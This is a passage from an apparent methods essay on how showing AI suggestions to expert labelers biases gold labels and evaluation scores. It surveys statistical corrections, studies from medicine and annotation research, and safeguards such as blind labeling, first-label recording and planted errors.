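Related models share many mistakes, as the two parsers did, so labels influenced by the first model also raise the second model's score. But the second model loses credit where it corrects a mistake that the expert adopted. Suppose B gives the same answers as A except that it corrects a quarter of A's mistakes. When the expert has adopted half of A's answers, A scores 87% and B 86.5%. B appears slightly worse because the labels contain many of the mistakes it corrected. Evaluators who reuse an old gold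 set to test a successor model could therefore miss a real improvement.

### Calibrating a verifier

Experts who accept the same wrong answers as a verifier also make it look stricter than it is. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong. The experts accept 80 of the wrong answers and label every right answer correctly. The verifier accepts 60 of the wrong answers, so its actual false acceptance rate is 30%.

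The labels mark only 120 answers as wrong. If the experts' mistakes are unrelated to the verifier's, the 80 wrong answers that the experts missed include about 24 of the 60 that the verifier accepted. The verifier's measured false acceptance rate is then still correct, at 30% (36 out of 120). But if the experts saw the verifier's verdicts, or the same persuasive explanations as the verifier, the 80 might include 50 of the 60. In that case, the verifier accepted only 10 of the 120 answers labeled wrong, and its measured false acceptance rate is 8.3%.

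Many verifiers give each answer a numerical score, and the evaluator sets the threshold above which an answer passes. Suppose this evaluator tolerates a false acceptance rate of 10%, or 20 of the 200 wrong answers. With independent label errors, the evaluator would measure a rate of 30% and raise the threshold, which would probably cause the verifier to reject more right answers. With the shared errors, the measured rate of 8.3% is already within the limit. The evaluator would leave the threshold alone, or even lower it, and the verifier would accept at least three times as many wrong answers as intended.

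The error carries over to other models when the evaluator uses the measured rates to correct their scores, as in the procedure that Lee and colleagues describe. The correction is

(share accepted − false acceptance rate) ÷ (acceptance rate for right answers − false acceptance rate)

Suppose the verifier accepts 720 of the 800 right answers, or 90%. The labels mark 880 answers as right, because the experts also accepted 80 wrong ones. The verifier accepts 50 of those 80 too, so its measured acceptance rate for right answers is 770 out of 880, or 87.5%.

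Now a new model gives answers, 70% of which are right. The verifier accepts 72% of them if its true error rates stay the same. Correcting that figure with the measured rates of 87.5% and 8.3% gives an estimated accuracy of 80%, which is further from the true 70% than the uncorrected 72% is.

Independent label errors distort the same calculation less. They leave the false acceptance rate at 30% but reduce the measured acceptance rate for right answers to 84.5%, and the corrected accuracy is 77%. Knowing how often the experts accept wrong answers is enough to remove this remaining error, but not the error from shared mistakes.

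### Why more labelers don't solve the problem

Taking the majority label of several experts works well against careless mistakes because experts working alone rarely make the same one, but it works badly when the same source misleads them all.

Suppose five experts, each right 90% of the time alone, see answers from a model that is right 80% of the time. They all adopt its answer on the same half of the questions, perhaps the hardest ones. On the other half, their majority label is right 99% of the time. The share of correct labels rises from 85% with one expert to 90% with five, but the model's score also rises, from 87% to 90%, further from the true 80%. The score rises because the four additional experts remove labeling mistakes that had marked some of the model's correct answers wrong, which had offset part of the inflation.

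If the experts copy the model on different questions, majority voting reduces false acceptance only when each expert rejects more than half of the model's mistakes. An expert who adopts a random half of the model's answers accepts 55% of its mistakes, including those she would have made alone, and a majority of five such experts accepts 59%. If each expert instead adopts 30% of the answers, a single expert accepts 37% of the mistakes and a majority of five accepts 27%.

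Requiring more votes doesn't make labels independent of AI suggestions. In an experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, 40% of GPT-4's tags were chosen by at least three of five crowdworkers when the workers saw no suggestions, compared with 81% to 87% when they did. Requiring all five to agree lowered both shares, but the share was then at least 3.5 times as high with suggestions as without them, compared with about twice as high under majority rule.

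A formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes that a panel is worth. If *k* judges make errors with an average correlation of *r*, the effective number of votes is

*k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes nine language models from seven families were worth. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such models would be worth only about 2.6.

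The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, almost the same share as its best member. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%, and more sophisticated ways of combining votes closed little of that gap. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time.

Experts may be more independent than the models Kohli studied. Kohli's figures for human annotators on the three sets of items are higher, from 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, but those annotators had not all seen the same model's answer. Showing every expert on a panel the same answer gives their errors a common cause, which is what made the model panel so weak.

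### How agreement statistics mislead

Agreement between labelers can rise even as their accuracy falls. Two experts who are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions. If each copies the answers of a model on half of the questions, and the model is right 80% of the time with mistakes unrelated to theirs, their accuracy falls to 85%. But they now agree on 91% of the questions if they copy on the same half, and on 82.5% if each copies on an independently chosen random half.

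Influenced labels also affect tests of whether a model can replace human annotators. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for cases without gold labels. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. The researcher leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how closely that person and the model each match the remaining annotators. The model passes if it does well enough against at least half of the annotators, after an allowance for its lower cost.

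With blind labels, the model in the example would agree with each expert 74% of the time, less often than the experts would agree with each other (82%). If each expert had adopted the model's answers on an independently chosen random half of the items, the model would agree with each expert 87% of the time, and the experts would agree with each other 82.5% of the time. The model could then pass as a good substitute for the experts, even though it is wrong twice as often as they are when they work without it.

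### Prediction-powered inference

Several statistical methods combine a few expert labels with many automated ones. They correct the bias of the automated labels, so an evaluator might hope that they would also correct the influence of a model on its labelers. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced one of the best known. To estimate an average, such as the share of a model's answers that are right, the method calculates

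average prediction on unlabeled items − average of (prediction − label) on labeled items

The second term, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the rectifier, measures how far off the predictions are on average. Suppose the verifier accepts 72% of 10,000 answers from the new model, which is right 70% of the time. Experts label a separate random sample of 300. If their labels are correct, the verifier will accept about two percentage points more of the sample than the experts do, and subtracting those two points from 72% gives 70%.

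The benefit is a narrower confidence interval. With *n* labeled and *N* unlabeled items, a 95% interval extends on each side of the estimate by

1.96 × √[variance of (prediction − label) ÷ *n* + variance of predictions ÷ *N*]

The 300 labels alone would give a margin of error of about 5.2 percentage points. Adding the verifier's predictions reduces this to 4.6. A verifier that disagreed with the experts on only 5% of answers would reduce it to about 2.7.

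Angelopoulos and colleagues guarantee the interval without assuming anything about the predictions' accuracy, but they treat the labels as the truth and use "labeled" and "gold-standard" interchangeably. If the labels are wrong, the rectifier measures the verifier against the wrong standard. Suppose the experts again accept 40% of wrong answers. They will mark 82% of the new model's answers as right, so the method adds ten points to the verifier's 72% and reports 82%. A better verifier would not correct this error, because the average prediction cancels out of the calculation and leaves the average label.

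In this case, even unrelated expert mistakes would bias the estimate, because every mistake counts a wrong answer as right. Shared mistakes also narrow the interval, which would make the evaluator more confident in an estimate of 82% that is 12 points too high. If the experts and the verifier accept the same wrong answers as often as in the calibration example, the margin is about 4.0 points, compared with 5.1 if their mistakes are unrelated.

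A later version adjusts how much weight the predictions receive. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that for any fixed weight, the estimate remains unbiased even when the predictor is biased. But this again treats the labels as the quantity to estimate. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *No Free Lunch* that when the method chooses the weight from the data, it can do worse than using the labels alone. For normally distributed data, it helps only if the correlation between predictions and labels is at least 1 ÷ √(*n* − 2), or about 0.1 with 100 labels. Experts who copy the predictions raise this correlation, so their labels would make the method look more useful than it is.

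### Design-based supervised learning

Social scientists often want to know how a label varies with something else, such as whether one party's politicians propose more bills about the economy. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed design-based supervised learning for such questions. Researchers choose documents for expert labeling at random, with known probabilities that can differ between documents. They then train a model to predict the expert's label from the automated label and other information. For each document, they calculate

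prediction + (*R* ÷ *π*)(expert label − prediction)

Here *R* is 1 if an expert labeled the document and 0 if not, and *π* is the probability of choosing it for labeling. If experts label 100 of 10,000 documents at random, *π* is 0.01, so each labeled document's correction is multiplied by 100. The prediction cancels when we average over the random choice of documents, leaving the expert label. A poor prediction model therefore makes the results less precise but does not bias them in large samples.

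Using expert labels to correct automated ones can make a large difference when the expert labels are sound. In one simulation by Egami and colleagues, automated labels were 90% accurate, but 95% confidence intervals based on them contained the true value only 40% of the time. On a real set of texts about misinformation, intervals from the automated labels alone contained the reference value 0.6% of the time, compared with 96.2% for a new method that also used 100 expert labels. But the researchers took the reference value from human labels, and they acknowledge that the method can be sensitive to errors in the gold standard.

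In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) simulated datasets of 50,000 items, some of which were hard for both the human coders and the automated classifier. Two fallible coders labeled about a tenth of each dataset, and their majority label, with ties broken at random, served as the gold standard. In all 1,000 simulations of each of three scenarios, the 95% interval for the effect under study missed the true value. The majority vote did not help because the hard items misled both coders.

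The same labels gave nearly correct estimates of a simpler quantity, the overall share of positive items. These estimates were off by less than one percentage point on average, probably because the coders' false positives and false negatives almost cancelled. Mistakes that come from accepting a persuasive model's wrong answers would mostly go in one direction, so an evaluator couldn't count on them cancelling.

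Chew and Williams propose having an adjudicator review a random sample of the coders' work. Their method uses the adjudicated items to correct the coders' labels, then uses the corrected labels to adjust the automated ones. In the three scenarios, the intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, as they should. But when the simulated adjudicator was wrong on 5% of items, with more errors at high values of the variable under study, that share fell to about 78%. The method treats the adjudicator's labels as the gold standard, so an adjudicator who sees and follows the model's output would reintroduce the model's bias.

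Chew and Williams also advise giving items on which the coders agree some chance of review, since both coders may have made the same mistake.

Comparing the two methods on real data can't reveal this kind of failure if the comparison relies on expert labels. In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) tested both on four datasets with automated labels from four models. They judged each method by how closely it matched the result they would have obtained with expert labels for every item. By this standard, design-based supervised learning was usually more accurate than prediction-powered inference, although its results varied more between datasets. If the experts had shared a model's mistakes, the standard would have contained them too. The paper lists the assumption that expert labels are true as a limitation.

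### Incorporation bias and review bias in medicine

Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests face the same problem. They compare the test under study, the index test, with a reference standard that is supposed to give the true diagnosis. *Incorporation bias* arises when the index test is part of the reference standard. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* gives the example of testing whether a hand X-ray can predict which broken fingers will need surgery. Surgeons look at the X-ray when they decide whether to operate, so it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict.

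*Diagnostic review bias* arises when the person who interprets the reference standard knows the result of the index test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study that compared ultrasound with venography, an X-ray of the veins. The study did not make clear whether the doctors who read the venograms already knew the ultrasound results. A doctor who knows the ultrasound was positive may search harder for a clot on the venogram.

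Labeling projects can have incorporation bias or review bias. If an expert edits a model's pre-annotation, the labels she leaves unchanged are the model's own output, which is incorporation. If she examines a patient's record herself after seeing the model's diagnosis, the risk is review bias. The two can overlap, because an expert who sees the diagnosis may judge some items herself and copy the model's answer on others. In the formula for measured accuracy, the items she copies correspond to incorporation, and review bias would change how accurately she judges the rest.

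Incorporation bias can greatly inflate a test's apparent accuracy. *How does study quality affect the results of a diagnostic meta-analysis?* includes an analysis of 22 studies that looked for bacteria in urine under a microscope. The analysis used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is higher when a test better separates sick from healthy patients. After adjustment for other study features, this ratio was 3.0 times as high in studies that had not avoided incorporation bias (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 5.5). For a test with 80% sensitivity and specificity, tripling the ratio is equivalent to raising both to about 87%.

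The estimate is uncertain, since the unadjusted figure was 24.5, with an interval from 1.0 to 604.4, and the studies may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. The estimate also covers only one test for one condition, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in AI labels.

The evidence on review bias in the same meta-analysis is harder to interpret. In one comparison, studies that avoided review bias reported an odds ratio 5.5 times as high as studies that were unclear about whether they had. Review bias should produce the opposite pattern. But some of the unclear studies may also have avoided it, and the unclear studies may have been weaker in other ways. The adjusted analysis also did not retain this factor. Experiments that show the same readers the same images with and without AI output give much better evidence of how knowing one result changes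 the interpretation of another.

Pooling more medical studies can't restore lost independence. *Diagnostic accuracy of tongue diagnosis for stroke syndrome differentiation* reviewed studies of whether signs on the tongue can identify categories of stroke in traditional Chinese medicine. In those studies, the tongue signs were part of the reference diagnosis, or the researchers had not shown that they weren't. The review concludes that this may have inflated sensitivity and specificity by an unknown amount and that no meta-analytic adjustment can restore the independence.

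## Ways to keep expert labels independent

The most reliable protection is blind labeling. The evaluator runs the model separately and compares its answers with the expert's labels after the expert has finalized them.

The main drawback of blind labeling is that it is slower. Annotators of the Polish texts needed about 50% longer without the model's labels, and the policy experts worked at less than half their assisted speed. Blind labels also contain slips and omissions that a suggestion might have prevented. Labelers may still consult a chatbot on their own. Supervised sessions make this harder, and an evaluator who can't supervise can at least ask labelers which tools they used.

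### Recording a label before the AI output appears

To get both an independent label and a second look, an evaluator can save the expert's label before showing her the AI output. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. The radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 findings. A model flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%. Mars had chosen that threshold when it used the model to help radiologists label training data, so the conditions were close to those of a real labeling project.

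Eleven radiologists saw the flags along with the X-ray. The other eight answered before seeing the flags, then clicked a button to reveal them and could revise their answers. The first group reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% for the second group. This difference is weak evidence because there were so few radiologists.

A comparison around the threshold is more convincing, because findings just below and just above 60% confidence should be similar. Reporting jumped by 24 percentage points at the threshold among radiologists who saw the flags immediately, and by 11 points among those who answered before seeing them. The second group hardly changed its answers after seeing the flags, so much of its 11-point jump probably reflects real differences between the findings. The flags would then account for a little over half of the 24-point jump.

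The AI's flags influenced radiologists most on findings that did not need immediate care. On the findings with the most reliable reference labels, radiologists who answered before seeing the flags were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, those who answered first were slightly less accurate (94% compared with 96%). Either difference could be due to chance.

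The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, so nearly all their final labels were ones they gave before seeing the AI's output. They averaged 191 seconds per image, against 189 in the other group, although individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a moderate difference. But they found the AI useful on only 17% of the images, against 36%, and felt that it did less to speed up their work. An evaluator doesn't need labelers to find the AI useful, but experts who find a procedure tedious may be harder to keep.

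Other experts revise their first answers much more. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants made numerical estimates from pathology images, first alone and then with AI advice. On average, they moved about halfway from their own estimate to the AI's, and further under time pressure. Someone who first estimated 30% and then saw an AI estimate of 50% would typically end near 40%. The radiologists' answers may have been more stable partly because a yes-or-no answer can't move partway. Since experts can't be relied on to keep their first answers, an evaluator has to save those answers.

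*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) provides limited evidence that answering before seeing a recommendation protects people from wrong advice. When participants saw a wrong recommendation in an urgent medical case, they still gave the right answer 36 times. In 29 of these, they had chosen it before the recommendation appeared. But people who answered early may have found the case easier.

### The first label or the revised one

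Experts' answers are often more accurate after they see AI output and revise. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) assigned 70 US physicians to see a GPT-4 system's analysis of written cases either before or after giving their own. Physicians who saw it before answering scored 85%. Those who saw it after answering scored 75% at first and 82% once they had revised their answers. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance.

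On the final diagnosis and next steps, the revised answers scored higher than the initial ones in 52 cases and lower in 12. If the aim is to treat the patient or train another model, this is a good reason to use the revised answers. Physicians who saw the AI first scored higher still on this part, by 8.9 points. But the researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone did at least as well as the physicians, so following it usually helped.

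An evaluator scoring the model that gave the advice should use the expert's first label, given before seeing the advice, because the revised label may repeat the model's answer. The dermatology physicians became more accurate after seeing CORA's answers, but they gave up about a third of their correct answers where CORA was wrong.

The evaluator can still use the revisions to find slips in the first labels. Another expert can choose between the original and revised labels without knowing which came first or that a model was involved. The evaluator should also send this expert a random sample of unchanged labels to catch mistakes that the first expert and the model share.

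Even if an expert labels each item before seeing the model's answer, she learns how the model tends to label, and this may influence her first label on the next item. Showing her the model's answers only after she has finished the whole batch prevents this. The form should also have no default answer. In the veterinary experiment, every finding started as "no", so a saved "no" could mean that the radiologist had ruled the finding out or had not considered it.

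Experts can also influence the model. Everett and colleagues had physicians paste their own answers into the chat before the AI gave a second opinion, and told the AI to ignore those answers. In a sample of these cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An evaluator should therefore generate the model's answer in a separate session, without the expert's label.

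### Making people think before they accept

Asking for a first answer is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people must think before they can accept a suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three such designs in a study of 199 members of the public. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

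In one design, participants answered before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then update their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in a third, they had to click a button to see it. Other participants either saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately or worked without AI.

On meals where the AI was wrong, participants picked the right ingredient 49% of the time without AI and 8% of the time with an immediate suggestion and explanation. The forcing designs raised accuracy to 27%, recovering a little under half of the loss, and reduced agreement with the wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%. Across all meals, participants with AI did about as well with forcing (57%) as without it (56%).

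Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three designs. But the design that asks for an answer first lets an evaluator save the answer participants gave without the AI's help and ignore their update. The other two designs leave only a label from someone who may have seen the AI's suggestion.

People who trusted and liked a design more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong. The benefit of forcing also depended on the person. When the AI was wrong and participants had to get both ingredients right, forcing raised the score from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy demanding mental work. Among the rest, the score rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

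Later work makes cognitive forcing look less dependable. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which the technique may have worsened automation bias, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and reduce performance. Labeling is repetitive, so an expert who sees the same prompt on 1,000 items may learn to click through it.

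### Warning cues from other models

General warnings about anchoring hardly helped the education analysts, and telling radiologists that the AI result would be deleted had only a small effect. A warning about the particular case could be more useful because the expert then knows where to spend her time. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a trial reported in June 2026, with 72 physicians trained in the use of AI. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could read ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors.

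One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a colored signal for each case. Qazi and colleagues write in the trial's registration that the color depended on the average confidence in the recommendation reported by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was above that level but below 100%, and green meant all three models were completely confident.

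Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If this score covers all six cases and the whole gain came from the three with errors, the gain on those three was about 15 points. The physicians saw both cues together, so we can't tell whether the signal or the accuracy figure helped more. The trial also had no group without AI, so physicians with the cues may still have done worse on the flawed cases than they would have alone.

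The researchers planted the errors in the recommendations, so there was no particular reason for the rating models to share them. The rating models may, however, share mistakes that a model makes naturally. Suppose the baseline accuracy is 85%. If the three models rate a planted error 40%, 50% and 60%, the average is 50%, which is below the baseline, and the signal is red. If all three share a natural mistake and rate it 85%, 90% and 95%, the average is 90% and the signal is orange. One low rating may not be enough to turn the signal red, since ratings of 98%, 98% and 65% average 87%, which is still above the baseline.

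The cue could do harm here, because an expert who was about to reject the answer would learn that three models had considerable confidence in it. At the average correlation Kohli measured between model judges, three models count as only about 1.7 independent votes. One of the three raters in this trial was GPT-5.1, the same model that generated the advice. In a test reported in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), a model chose between a wrong answer labeled as the AI's and a correct one labeled as a physician's. It picked the answer labeled as the AI's in about 70% of trials, whichever answer came first.

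Labels from experts who saw models' ratings are unsuitable for testing any of those models. An evaluator can still get some of the benefit of the ratings by hiding them from the expert and using them to decide which items need a second blind expert. A random sample of the other items should also get a second label, since a mistake that all the models share would not produce a low rating.

### Suggestions from a model that is not under test

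When blind labeling is too expensive, an evaluator can take suggestions from one model and test another. This helps more when the two models share fewer mistakes. In the parser experiment, it would have removed about 60% of the increase in scores.

The table shows what would happen to a tested model if an expert adopted half of the suggestions. The tested model and the suggesting models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the expert answers 90% correctly. The related suggesting model shares three-quarters of the tested model's mistakes.

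| Source of suggestions | Tested model's measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (blind labels) | 74% |
| An unrelated model | 71% |
| A related model | 82% |
| The tested model | 87% |

Suggestions from the related model still add eight points compared with blind labels. Suggestions from the unrelated model lower the score because the expert copies mistakes that the tested model did not make. If an evaluator used the same labels to compare several models, the models most like the suggesting model would have an advantage.

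Using another developer's model to make the suggestions may reduce this advantage, but Kohli found substantial correlation among models from seven families. The evaluator also needs to record which model made the suggestions, so that nobody later uses the labels to test that model or a close successor.

### Planted errors as a running check

Evaluators who show suggestions can monitor their labelers by planting wrong suggestions on items with known answers. The share of these errors that a labeler accepts directly measures false acceptance. To find how much of it the suggestions cause, the evaluator needs other experts to label the same items without seeing any suggestions.

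Reliable monitoring takes many planted errors. If a labeler accepts six out of 20, the estimated acceptance rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 52%. With 30 out of 100, it runs from about 22% to 40%. A small project can usually estimate the rate for its labelers as a group but not for each person. Every planted item also takes expert time without adding a gold label, and the evaluator has to keep the labels for these items out of the gold set.

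The choice of planted errors matters even more, because labelers may reject crude mistakes but accept the subtle ones that a strong model makes. Mistakes from earlier versions of the model are more realistic than invented ones, but if experts found them, the collection will lack the mistakes that experts miss. Biopsies, program tests and other checks that don't depend on an expert's opinion can supply some of those missed mistakes. Planted errors should also include omissions, such as a phrase in a hospital note that should have been marked but wasn't.

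Labelers who know that some suggestions contain planted errors may look more carefully, which would be useful if it lasted. But they may also learn to recognize the planted errors and relax on the rest. Neither effect is well established for long projects, because most planted-error experiments last only a session or two. If labelers accept many of the planted errors, that is a good reason to stop showing suggestions, but a low acceptance rate is weaker evidence that the suggestions are safe to show, because the test covers only the kinds of mistakes the evaluator thought to plant.

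### A randomized blind subset

An evaluator can measure how much a model's suggestions influence experts by hiding the suggestions on a random subset of items. This doesn't require knowing the right answers. Suppose experts label 200 of 1,000 items blind and the other 800 with the model's suggestions. They agree with the model on 74% of the blind items and 87% of the assisted ones. Because the blind items were chosen at random, the difference of 13 percentage points estimates how much the suggestions raised agreement.

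For two separate groups of items, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √[0.74 × 0.26 ÷ 200 + 0.87 × 0.13 ÷ 800] ≈ 0.065

The increase in agreement is therefore probably between 6.5 and 19.5 percentage points. The suggestions removed half of the disagreement (13 points out of 26), which gives a rough adoption rate of 50% (interval about 33% to 63%). Like the earlier estimates from annotation experiments, this one is probably too high.

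Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 200 blind items. The margin could not fall below about 0.061 however many assisted items were added, but splitting the 1,000 items equally would reduce it to 0.048. The formula treats the items as independent. If only two or three experts did the labeling, differences between them could make the real margin wider, so each expert should label some blind and some assisted items.

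The items that experts label blind have to be chosen at random. If experts chose them, they might pick the easy ones, and the comparison would mix the effect of item difficulty with the model's influence. Experts who have already seen hundreds of suggestions may also reproduce the model's labeling patterns in their blind labels, which would make the influence look smaller. Having each expert label the blind items first avoids this but introduces a practice effect. Using separate, randomly chosen groups of experts avoids both problems but requires more people.

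The 74% figure is free of the suggestions' influence, but it still includes the effect of the experts' own mistakes, so it is not the model's accuracy. If experts are right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the usual correction for their error rate gives an accuracy of 80%. The correction also widens the margin of error from about 6 points to nearly 8.

The evaluator has to estimate the 90% figure, preferably from items with verified answers. Agreement between two experts labeling blind can also provide an estimate, but it will be too high if the same items mislead both experts.

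The subset also doesn't correct the other 800 labels. A small difference in agreement may justify using them, although good and bad label changes can partly cancel out. If the difference is large, the evaluator can base the model's score on the blind items alone.

### Answers that experts have to read

Labels are hardest to keep independent when the expert has to judge the model's own answer. If the question has a short answer, the evaluator can make the labeling blind. The expert solves the problem from the question alone and saves her solution, and a program or another person then compares it with the model's.

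This works less well as problems get harder. Suppose the model gets 70 of 100 problems right and the expert gets 50, their mistakes are unrelated, and each problem has many possible answers. Both will be right on about 35, and matching answers are almost certainly correct unless the problem contains a common trap. Of the other 65, the model alone is right on about 35, the expert alone on about 15, and neither on about 15. If she settles these by reading the model's solutions, she is exposed to its arguments on exactly the problems she found difficult. Another expert who solves them blind can settle some, but solving a hard problem twice may take days.

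Even when a question has no single correct answer, such as what to advise a patient, an expert can write down what a good answer must include and what would make it dangerous before she reads the answer she is judging. She is then less likely to overlook an omission because the answer reads well. But her list may not cover an unexpected approach, so she must be free to accept a good answer that doesn't fit it. This means a persuasive answer can still influence her somewhat.

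Outside checks can replace part of an expert's judgment. To label a program, she can write tests from the problem statement before she reads the code, so that the code doesn't influence what she tests. She needs more than a handful of tests, because a wrong program can pass that many, as one did in Wen and colleagues' experiment. When people checked factual claims, retrieved passages helped them catch more mistakes than ChatGPT's explanations did. An expert should also look for her own sources, because the model's citations may leave out evidence against its answer.

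Formal proof gives the strongest check in mathematics. Someone writes the theorem and proof in a formal language, and a program verifies every step, however persuasive the original text was. The expert still has to confirm that the formal theorem matches the question. If the question concerns all integers and the formal version covers only positive ones, the proof can be valid and the answer to the question still wrong. Comparing the two statements is usually much easier than checking a long argument, but translating the proof can take a lot of work, and most expert questions can't be stated formally.

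The evaluator can also show the expert only the model's answer, although the answer alone can still anchor her. Hiding the model's rationale sometimes hides a mistake that would have shown her the answer was wrong. The expert can instead record a verdict on the answer alone, then read the rationale and record a second verdict, noting any step that changed her mind. Another expert can then check that step without reading the rest.

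When the item is an argument, such as a proof or a legal analysis, the evaluator can hide only the model's name and confidence. A two-sided explanation or a debate may help the expert find flaws, but it also gives her more model output to check. If she can't independently verify a crucial step, "unable to verify" is a more useful label than "correct". The evaluator should report how many items received that label, because leaving them out would remove many of the hardest questions from the test.
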